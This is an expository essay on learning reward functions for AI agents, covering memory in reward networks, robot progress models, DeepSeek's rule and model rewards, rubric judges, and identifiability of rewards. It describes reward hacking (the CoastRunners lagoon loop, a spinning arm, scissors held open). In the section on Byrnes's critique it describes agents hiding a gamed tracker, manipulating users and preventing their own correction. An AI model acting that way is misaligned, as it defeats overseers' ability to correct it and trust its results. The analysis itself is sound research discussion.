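A recurrent network does the same amount of computation at each step however long the history becomes, and no event is automatically excluded because of its age. But its summary of the past has a fixed size, and the network has to learn what to keep in it. This is difficult when hundreds of steps separate an event from the reward it affects, because the training signal has to pass back through all of them. One misread frame can distort the summary for a long time. Recurrence also makes a frozen network harder to inspect, because designers need the whole preceding history to reproduce a score, rather than a short stored clip.

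Attention avoids the compression. A transformer layer compares the observations in its window directly, so an event from 1,000 steps ago is as accessible as the latest frame. The number of comparisons per layer grows with the square of the number of observations, so 16 observations require 256 comparisons, while 3,000 observations (five minutes at ten per second) require nine million. Storing earlier results reduces the work for each new step, but memory use still grows with the window. Zhang and colleagues write that longer context gives stronger evidence about progress but makes a model harder to use while the robot is acting.

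Designers can also combine these methods. *ReCAT* (2026) describes a robot policy with a stack of recurrent layers, one attention layer in the middle, and separate access to the current observation. It succeeded in 66.7% of real-robot trials, compared with 8.3% for the best policy with a short history. How much memory helps depends heavily on the task. In *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), adding memory to a policy raised success from 22% to 86% on a task where the necessary information had disappeared from view, but it made little difference where the robot could partly infer its progress from the current scene. Both results concern policies, but a reward network has the same problem when the evidence it needs is missing from the current observation.

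All three designs need training data that covers combinations of past and present. If every recorded player lit a fire within the first minute, an agent that lights one in the tenth minute produces a history unlike any in the data, even though a single frame of its fire looks ordinary. A long input also contains more misleading clues. If players with good fires had usually gathered a lot of wood earlier, the network might learn to reward the gathering.

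The labels have to be based on as much of the past as the network sees. When people compare clips of one or two seconds, as they did for Christiano and colleagues, their answers carry no information about anything earlier, so the network learns nothing useful from a longer window. For the campfire, a sensible window is about as long as a load of wood burns, because earlier observations are poor evidence of whether the fire is still alight.

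### A reward that reads a whole lifetime

A reward function with memory can sometimes make up for an agent's lack of memory. Sorg and colleagues showed this with a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There was always a worm at the end of one corridor, and each time the bird ate it, a new one appeared in another corridor. The bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square, and it planned as if its current observation were the full state.

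With a reward only for eating, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Adding a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current location, which requires a record of the past, raised the rate to about one worm every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate one about every 9 steps.

Here the researchers chose the form of the bonus by hand and searched for the best weights. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to produce the entire reward. Its input covers the agent's whole lifetime, which spans many episodes (separate attempts at a task). At each step, the network receives the latest state, the action, the environment's reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. An LSTM, a recurrent network built to retain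 information over long periods, combines these with earlier inputs, and the network outputs one number as the reward.

Each lifetime starts with a randomly initialised policy that has no memory. An ordinary learning algorithm trains this policy using only the network's reward. The network itself is trained to maximise the lifetime return, which is the discounted sum of the environment's rewards over all the episodes in that lifetime. The method therefore still needs a reward from the environment, and the network learns which rewards to give so that an agent collects more of it.

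The weights of the reward network affect the lifetime return only indirectly, by changing what the policy learns. A meta-gradient follows this path backwards. Let η stand for the reward network's weights, θ for the policy's and G for the lifetime return:

dG/dη = dG/dθ × dθ/dη

Suppose θ and η are single numbers and one policy update adds 0.2η to θ. Raising η by 1 then raises the updated θ by 0.2. If each unit of θ adds 3 to the lifetime return, each unit of η adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so training increases η. A lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through, so the researchers calculated the effect over five updates at a time and used a separate recurrent value function to estimate the return over the rest of the lifetime.

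They trained a reward network for each of four grid worlds:

- *Empty Rooms* has four rooms and an invisible goal, which stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it.
- *Random ABC* has three objects whose values change from one lifetime to the next. B is never worth more than zero and C never less, while A can be better or worse than C. The network learned to steer agents to A and C in the early episodes and to the better of the two from then on.
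- *Key-Box* adds a key that the agent has to collect before it can open a box containing one of these rewards. Agents trained on the environment's reward never learned to open a box, but agents trained on the network's reward did.
- *Non-stationary ABC* swaps the values of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before the swap, the network started to give negative rewards for the current best choice. This made the policy less committed to that choice and quicker to adapt.

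To measure the value of history, Zheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the current step. Their learning curves show clearly worse performance, as one would expect, since a network with no record of what A and C were worth cannot reward the better one. Training for the return of a single episode instead of a lifetime also did worse in every world except Empty Rooms. Trying a bad object lowers the return of that episode, but what the agent learns from it raises later returns.

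The finished networks also worked for agents unlike those in their training. In Random ABC, they successfully trained agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning. This worked because the networks rewarded changes in the agent's situation rather than particular actions. A trained policy transferred instead of the reward network did poorly when the controls were reversed. In the original setup, however, a transferred recurrent policy did better than the learned reward because it did not have to start from scratch.

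Zheng and colleagues describe these results as generalisation to changed dynamics, but only the effects of the agent's actions changed; the room and the objects stayed the same. The worlds were also tiny, and each network trained on many simulated lifetimes from the same world. The experiments show that a reward network can make good use of a long history, but they are weak evidence that designers could train one this way for a physical robot.

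### Progress, mistakes and recovery in robots

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement on a real robot. Its reward network estimates how much progress a robot has made between two moments, and one version also receives panels of earlier frames from the same attempt. A two-armed robot had to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row, so similar scenes recurred at different stages of the task. The reward network's weights were fixed while the robot learned.

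The researchers also trained the network with and without edited images of failures, such as an empty grasp, and of harmless changes to the scene. The table gives results for the robot and the average success rate on three simulated tasks.

| Reward | Successful insertions, of 80 | Full sequences, of 20 | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 48 | 8 | 85.8% |
| With network, no history | 46 | 7 | 72.2% |
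| With network and history | 67 | 13 | 75.1% |
| With network and edited images, no history | 50 | 9 | 80.6% |
| With network, edited images and history | 71 | 15 | 86.8% |

On the repeated insertions, history added 21 successes with or without the edited images, and a network without history was no better than the success signal alone. In simulation, history added only 2.9 or 6.2 percentage points, probably because those tasks, such as putting down a cup, are less repetitive. The success signal alone did well there, but with 1,000 rounds of training, compared with 300 for the networks.

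Xu and colleagues found that showing more history in larger panels sometimes lowered accuracy when the budget for visual input was fixed. Standard tests could also have hidden the benefit of history. On recorded videos, history raised the correlation between predicted progress and the correct order of frames only from 0.967 to 0.986.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles to train and test models that can track progress even when the robot makes mistakes. They marked the frames in which something went wrong. The progress value that a model is trained to predict falls during a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers. Their model, REMORA, keeps eight recurrent memory slots for each camera and updates them with every frame.

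On the parcel task, Wang and colleagues compared recurrent memory with windows of four frames. The average error was 1.49 percentage points of progress when the window spanned a tenth of a second, 1.20 when it spanned one second and 1.14 when it spanned three. Recurrent memory reduced the error to 1.10, only 3.3% below the longest window, and it also made the estimates steadier. The researchers did not test a model without any history, and only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contained a mistake.

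Mistakes were much more common in the bottle test, where they occurred in 25 of 120 recordings. REMORA assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress, and when two stages look alike, the probabilities can have two peaks. In this test, a simpler form of memory, choosing the peak closest to the previous estimate, gave an average error of 3.31 points, compared with 6.04 for taking the median each time. An earlier model, SARM, had a similar error of 3.47 and ranked moments by progress slightly better, but its estimates were far less steady. The researchers tested these models only on recordings and did not use them to train a robot.

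Memory can also be stored outside the network. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a counter to track which step of the task the robot has reached. A language model divides the task into steps and writes reward code for each one, and only the current step's code is active. A vision-language model can check camera images to decide when to advance the counter.

Results from this system help show whether the policy needs the same memory as the reward. In three sets of simulated tasks, with the simulator deciding when each step was complete, average success with the step-by-step reward was 67.8% if the policy could also read the counter and 46.9% if it could not. When the researchers made the rewards for all steps active at once, success was 42.8% with the counter and 40.2% without. On one set, a policy that could not read the counter did worse with the step-by-step reward (46.4%)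 than with all the rewards active (53.0%). Two moments that look identical to such a policy can earn different rewards, so it cannot learn the right action for each. The memoryless agents in the grid worlds avoided much of this problem because they kept learning, so their behaviour could change along with the reward.

A counter can also be wrong, and advancing too early does more harm than advancing too late. When the researchers made the system accept 30% of unfinished steps as complete, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. Rejecting 30% of finished steps left success at 66.0%, because the system could recognise the step as complete at a later check. The counter also has to be able to go backwards. In another test, the researchers undid some of a robot's progress partway through a task. Policies with a counter that could only advance recovered in 1.5% of trials. When a vision-language model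 could move the counter back, the same policies recovered in 76.0% of trials, without any training in recovery.

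## What becomes of the objective when nobody writes it down?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, timing every lap to hit them just as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

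Nothing in the reward code had malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) explained the behaviour as a side effect of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means that the extra reward F has this form:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ measures how promising a state is. For the boat, it could be the share of the course completed. Without discounting, a boat that moves from 0.30 to 0.35 gains 0.05 and loses it on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing. A boat rewarded for hitting a target that reappears, however, earns points on every lap.

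A programmer can make this repair because the share of a course completed is easy to compute. Leike and colleagues were interested in tasks for which nobody can write such a measure. They argued that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and proposed learning the reward from feedback. Their proposal assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining a cat. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this second assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, but a wrong explanation can be persuasive.

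In response to the boat example, OpenAI's researchers suggested learning from demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games, which might yield a "common sense" reward for racing. They also warned that a reward function containing a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

### A written and a trained objective compared

The hand-written campfire reward, which checks the variable "fire lit", fits on one line. Any programmer can read it and ask what it leaves out. The designers can print every weight of a reward network, but they can't tell from the weights what it rewards. To find out, they have to feed it recordings and look at the scores. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in having a separate reward model, because anyone who understands it knows what the agent is optimising for, but a large network is hard to understand.

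Reading a hand-written rule may not reveal its flaws either. The CoastRunners score was simple, but the researchers did not foresee what the agent would do in the lagoon, because the flaw came from how the rule interacted with the layout of the course and the timing of the targets. Designers often discover errors in both hand-written and learned rewards by training an agent and watching it.

Learned and hand-written objectives differ most in how errors are corrected. Suppose the designers of the toy network in the first section want it to stop rewarding sunsets, which scored 0.3. Lowering the flame weight from 2 to 1.5 brings the sunset down to −0.1, but it lowers the score of a real fire that is too far away to hear (flame 0.9, no crackle, health 0.8) from 0.5 to 0.05. With a large network, developers would add sunsets to the training data and retrain, which can shift other scores in ways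 that only further testing reveals. With a written rule, a programmer can usually add a condition that changes only the faulty case.

If the agent sets the forest alight, which nobody planned for, the written rule still gives 1 as long as the variable stays true. In the toy network, flame and crackle rise to 1 and health falls to 0.5, so the reward is 2 + 1 + 0.75 − 2.5 = 1.25, slightly more than the 1.2 for a proper campfire. Both scores are wrong, but anyone who read the written rule could predict its error. The network's advantage is that it can generalise. If judges had disliked clips of burning trees, a well-trained network might also give a burning hut a low score, even though nobody had thought of huts.

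A written rule has an author and wording that others can dispute, whereas the content of a trained objective comes from everyone who selects the clips, instructs the judges and does the judging. Leike and colleagues did not settle whose preferences an agent should follow or how to weigh different users' preferences, and claimed that their method works with any answer. But a developer gives an answer by recruiting judges. Suppose 60% of them always prefer a large fire and 40% a small one. A network trained on their pooled comparisons will score the clip with the large fire higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It would learn the same gap if every judge were unsure and chose the large fire 60% of the time. The agent then builds large fires, and the reward doesn't show that the judges disagreed.

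### Specification by other means

Developers who train a reward network still specify an objective, but they do it through a series of smaller decisions. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used one reward network for helpfulness and another for safety when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built both networks.

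The helpfulness network learned from 66,000 comparisons between answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers, so its judgments became part of the next model's objective. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because a model may favour whichever answer comes first. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, so the network got no direct training on pairs with similar scores. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers to keep the network from simply rewarding length.

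For safety, the developers collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The reward therefore still depended indirectly on a written specification.

The safety network took the model's reasoning and final answer as input, while the helpfulness network took only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning. A reward network's architecture restricts its objective in a similar way. A network that scores campfires cannot reward crackling if it has no audio input, or reward a fire for lasting all night if it sees only four consecutive frames.

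Even the length of training was part of the specification. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The same reward network might have produced a worse model if they had used it from the start. A later section discusses this effect, called overoptimisation.

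### The case for written rules

On mathematics, programming and logic problems, DeepSeek's developers used no reward network at all. They first trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward was the sum of two written checks with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format check required the model to put its reasoning between designated markers.

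*DeepSeek-R1* says it avoids neural reward models here because its developers found them susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The developers also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, they gave these up because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and because the problems of hacking and retraining remain.

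On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Comparing answers with a known solution remains valid however good the policy becomes, whereas a reward network may receive answers unlike any in its training data. However, the comparison gives an answer that is right by luck the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

The rules also didn't cover style, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the developers added a third written reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning more readable. This is an example of how easily developers can correct a written objective once they notice what is missing.

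But most requests to a chatbot have no known answer to compare with. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible, because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but the developers still used a learned reward model for creative writing and to decide whether a freely worded answer matched the reference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the rules, describing simple checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the conventional reward network with a different kind of judge, discussed below.

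### When the rule is wrong

Rules resist manipulation only if they measure the right thing. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to answer questions about charts but rewarded it only for the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold, so reward can climb steeply while the model makes almost no progress on the task. The experiment does not show how often developers' rules fail, because nobody would choose format as the entire objective for a real product.

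Their other experiments used more realistic rules. Models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One written reward scored the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. After training, a larger model judged 42.6% of the smallest model's responses to be reward hacking. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer cut this to 25.5%. Adding a second keyword check, meant to test whether the response used evidence from the image, raised it again to 27.7%. The same pattern appeared at all four model sizes. A model can satisfy the second check by naming objects, whether or not it has used the image properly.

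On the chart questions, a model judged the visual evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in it. The keyword results support this, but the comparison with the model judge is weaker evidence because it involved a different task and the same model judged the evidence during training and the final results. Some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

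A language model can also write the rule itself. Two such systems, Eureka and URDP, prompt a model to write several versions of a reward function in code, train an agent on each and use the results to revise the code. In *Causal Reward World Models* (June 2026), Yang, Tong and colleagues examined the reward functions that these systems generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands.

| System | Gave no useful learning signal | High reward but failed task |
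|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In a task with scissors, the code rewarded the robot for having them open, so the agent held them slightly open and collected reward without completing the task. In a pot-lifting task, the code rewarded the speed of the lift, but the signal was so noisy that the agent learned nothing.

Nearly a third of Eureka's reward functions failed in one of the two ways. These figures include bad candidates that both systems are designed to discard, so the functions they finally select should be better. On the hardest tasks, agents trained on code that the model wrote in a single attempt, without such trials, almost never succeeded. Yang and colleagues also applied single-attempt code to recordings of a real robot, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each of three tasks. The code scored the success above the failure in 62.5%, 47.9% and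 51.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers' method first varies the parts of a reward in simulation to learn which of them cause success, then tells the language model what it found. Average success on six new tasks was 85%, compared with 9% when the language model had to guess the causal links from the task description. The researchers were promoting their own method and used only one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for these tests. Still, the large gap suggests that understanding the words of a task description is not enough to write a good reward for the task.

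### Rubrics, written by people or models and applied by a model

A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language, like a teacher's marking scheme. A model judges whether the behaviour meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_nc_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

Here c is 1 if the judge finds a criterion met and 0 if not, and w is its weight. A campfire rubric might have three equally weighted criteria: a fire is burning in the ring, nothing outside the ring is burning, and the agent is unhurt. An agent that burns down the forest and injures itself scores at most one third.

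Rubrics fall between code and a reward network in how readable they are. Anyone can read the criteria, argue about them and add a missing one. But the judge's weights, which aren't readable, determine what counts as "burning", and the judge might still count a picture of a fire.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, rubrics guide the training on tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network also acts as the judge, a generative reward model that can reason in words before it gives a score. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek's developers report that this method needs few human annotations and produces highly robust scores. However, the model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes in judging that it makes in answering, and its scores can drift because the judge keeps changing during training.

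Rubrics can be an efficient way to train. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models wrote the criteria for research tasks that require searching for and combining information. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on 1,000 to 3,000 of these tasks, outperformed alternatives trained on roughly ten times as many. The researchers attribute this to rewarding the models for covering everything an answer should contain, which a single verdict on the answer does not do. The benchmark results do not show whether the models would have learned to exploit the judge if they had trained for longer.

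A readable criterion can also be harmful without looking harmful. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) includes a test for this. One language model adds a criterion to a good rubric that sounds plausible but makes the rubric worse, and another model has to decide which version is better. In the campfire rubric, "the agent keeps gathering wood" might be such a criterion. Good players do gather wood, but an agent could keep gathering it after the fire has gone out.

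### A reward that adapts to the user

All these objectives stay much the same until a developer changes them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the 2025 proposal mentioned in the first section, Silver and Sutton describe a reward that the user's reactions would keep changing. They first object that human judges cannot reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. An expert rating a cake recipe before anyone has baked it might miss that it is good, but someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. They call a reward like the eater's report "grounded" because it measures the consequences of an action. Other examples are exam results, resting heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

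No single measurement would make a good objective for a general assistant, so the reward network would select and combine measurements according to what the user wants. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction would then serve to fine-tune the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels:

- The agent learns a policy that earns a high return from the current reward network.
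- The reward network changes so that policies trained on it earn better feedback from the user.

Zheng and colleagues trained their lifetime rewards in a similar way, but with the environment's own reward instead of user feedback. User feedback is appealing because a small amount of it could direct a large amount of learning.

Suppose the fitness reward is 0.5 × steps + 0.5 × sleep, with each measured as a share of a daily target. A user who meets both targets produces a reward of 1. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network might change the weights to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep.

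Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan would fail. His target is a future agent that learns mainly by reinforcement and plans well in the real world. He does not apply the argument to current chatbots, which get much of their behaviour from human text. It has four premises:

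1. A capable agent can game every reward that the network might select.
2. It can also game the user's feedback, which guides the selection.
3. Choosing flexibly among bad rewards still yields a bad reward.
4. An agent that foresees a correction can prevent it.

In the fitness example, the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, as Byrnes suggests. If the tracker registers five times the target, the reward is 3 with the original weights and 2.2 with the adjusted ones. Setting the weight on steps to zero would stop this, but then the reward would depend only on sleep, and the agent could drug the user. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a 100-dimensional "snake pit", where a sophisticated method of choosing doesn't help because every option is bad.

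### Can an agent game every candidate?

A mathematical result gives the claim some support. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the return from one can never lower the return from the other. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often each situation occurs, so if two rewards weight situations differently, some change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

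The theorem is weaker than Byrnes needs. It guarantees that some harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be serious. For finite sets of policies, the same work proves that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. Byrnes relies mainly on examples and on challenging readers to propose a reward function so that he can explain how an agent could game it.

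On the other side, Leike and colleagues argue that if any histories correspond to acceptable behaviour, some reward function makes them optimal, for instance one that rewards only those histories. Byrnes also thinks that a good reward function probably exists, so his premise must be about the rewards that this particular plan could select. He pictures a list of about a hundred measurements with adjustable weights, and admits that this is his reading of a vague proposal. Silver and Sutton's text allows for much more. A network that reads the user's conversations and camera images could, in principle, give a very low score to a stolen tracker or a drugged user.

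Byrnes expects agents to game a richer learned reward too, but in different ways. Whether he is right depends on how large the network's errors are and how well an agent can find them, and no theorem proves or disproves his prediction. The lagoon and scissors examples show that agents do find such errors, even in rewards that look sensible. I accept the premise for simple combinations of measurements, but not for every possible network.

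A shorter horizon would limit the damage. A reward for fitness over the next hour gives the agent little reason to gather money or power. Byrnes agrees, but objects that a short horizon also rules out the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want their agents to make.

### Does flexible choice help?

Switching between options can be useful even when every option is bad. A heater that is always on makes a room too hot, and one that is always off leaves it too cold, but a thermostat keeps the room comfortable by switching between the two. Silver's reply relies on this kind of correction. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. Silver argues that if the system also received signals of human distress, it would choose a different combination of rewards as soon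 as the paperclips became a problem. Silver adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They write that trial and error can often correct misaligned rewards, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

The thermostat works because the room does not interfere with it. In the fitness example, the paint shaker earns a reward of 3 a day and honest exercise earns 1. An agent that uses its current reward to plan 100 days ahead would gain 200 by hiding the shaker from the user. This assumes that the agent cares about its future reward, which a later section examines. If it does, correction fails because the agent has a reason to prevent it. Byrnes's fourth premise supplies this reason, which is missing from the third.

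Silver and Sutton say their design can also be viewed as making the user's feedback the agent's overall objective, with the reward network only a means to it. The agent would then lose nothing from a correction. But it would gain by deceiving or pressuring the user into giving good feedback, which is Byrnes's second premise. Better measurements of distress would make this harder, but the agent could still influence the person or the sensor that produces them.

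A commenter on Byrnes's essay was more optimistic, arguing that reward hacking makes agents less useful, since code that only appears to work has little value, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes answered that developers could get by with a reward button, which the user presses only after confirming that the work succeeded, for example once the money is in the bank. The button would be enough to make an agent profitable, and it would keep working until the agent could seize it or manipulate the person pressing it. It would work badly from the start for alignment research, where experts disagree about which arguments are correct and the agent would learn to produce convincing ones.

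## Do the training data determine the intended reward?

A reward network can agree with all of its training data and still give wrong scores elsewhere, for four reasons. Several different rewards may fit the data equally well. The network may rely on a cue that merely tends to accompany good behaviour. The people who judge the behaviour may not see everything that matters. The data may also contain too few examples of what the agent later does. These problems call for different remedies. For example, a larger sample of clips gradually covers rarer behaviour, but it does not correct errors that judges make because they cannot see something important.

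### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The previous section introduced potential-based shaping. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that r and r′ have the same best policies. This is an obstacle to inferring a reward from behaviour, because an expert who pursues r acts just like one who pursues r′.

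Suppose an agent starts in a dark camp and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent can fetch wood and then light a fire, which ends the task, or it can give up at once. Let Φ be 2 in the camp, 5 at the woodpile and 0 at the end.

| Step | r | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch wood | −1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Light the fire | 3 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −2 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

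Under r, fetching wood and lighting the fire has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and giving up has a return of 0. Under r′, the returns are 1.5 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.3 and −2. Both returns are lower by 2, the value of Φ in the camp, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. Lighting the fire is still better than giving up by 1.7. But r′ gives a reward of −2 for lighting the fire, even though that is the goal of the task, so designers who checked the rewards one step at a time would probably conclude that r′ was wrong.

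*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that no other change is safe, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, unless designers know more about the environment.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with different kinds of training data. They assumed unlimited data, a fully visible state and people who behave exactly as the learning algorithm expects. Real data are finite and people don't always behave as expected, so in practice the data rule out fewer rewards than the table shows.

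| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A perfect expert's choices in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Choices of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is split between its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
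| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the reward and, in some environments, much more |

Mistakes make the data more informative. A judge who never errs will always rank a large fire above a small one and a small one above none. This ranking doesn't show whether a guaranteed small fire is better than a 50% chance of a large one. Suppose instead that the judge picks the large fire over the small one 60% of the time, and the small fire over none 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the differences in reward are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If no fire is worth 0, a small fire is worth 2.20 and a large one 2.61, so the gamble is worth 1.30 and the small fire is better. This calculation assumes that people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry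 model.

The strong result for fragments also depends on comparing fragments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty fragment. Judges typically compare clips of equal length, and those comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward. The toy network from the first section gives 1.2 for sitting by the fire and −1.3 for sitting in the dark. Subtracting 2 from every score gives −0.8 and −3.3, which predicts the same choices between clips of equal length. In a game of fixed length, the best policy also stays the same. But if the agent can end the game early by walking off a cliff, the subtraction changes the best policy from sitting by the fire to walking off the cliff.

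Skalse and colleagues find that most of the ambiguity in the table does not change which policy is best in the environment that supplied the data. The exception is error-free comparisons, which are not enough to determine the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged in a new environment, if the discount factor stays the same.

The training data do not determine how reward is split between an action's possible outcomes. Suppose damp wood catches fire half the time. A reward of 2 when it catches and 0 when it fails averages 1, and so does a reward of 0 when it catches and 2 when it fails, so experts with either reward would make the same choices. In a drier forest, where the wood catches 90% of the time, the first reward averages 1.8 and the second 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an action's outcome probabilities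 change, a reward can fit the old data perfectly and still give that action any average value under the new probabilities.

This result applies to demonstrations and requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome. People who compare clips can see whether the wood caught fire, so their judgements distinguish the two rewards. But those judgements provide no information about events that could not happen in the training environment. Collecting data in several environments would reduce the ambiguity. Combining different kinds of data from one environment would often help less, since most kinds leave similar ambiguities.

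### Cues that happen to accompany success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a network can go badly wrong even with data that look more than sufficient. They used three simulated robot tasks: Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

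Each task's hand-written reward served as the intended reward. The researchers recorded an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the hand-written reward to pick the better recording in each pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons from 324 recordings. They trained the network on these comparisons, froze it, and then trained an agent on its scores for a million steps.

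| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from the learned rewards, not the learning algorithm, since the agents had found the behavior that the networks scored most highly. In Reacher, the network gave the failing policy a return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. On the other two tasks, the learned reward also gave the failing policy the higher return.

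In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affects the ranking of recordings with moderate speeds, but the agent could spin much faster than the arm did in any recording.

The network for Feeding should have rewarded a small distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where a simpler rule works just as well. This rule gives a higher score the further the spoon moves towards the back of the head. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth might score −10, a spoon at the mouth 0, and a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth +20. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

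These networks received lists of measurements, so the researchers could delete individual inputs. In Reacher, the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates have no effect on the hand-written reward, which depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractor features. Deleting all of them improved the agent drastically, and it did worse the more of them remained. Deletion did not help in Feeding, where the network needs the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Designers cannot easily delete the irrelevant part of a camera's input, because the same pixels may show the fire in one frame and a sunset in the next.

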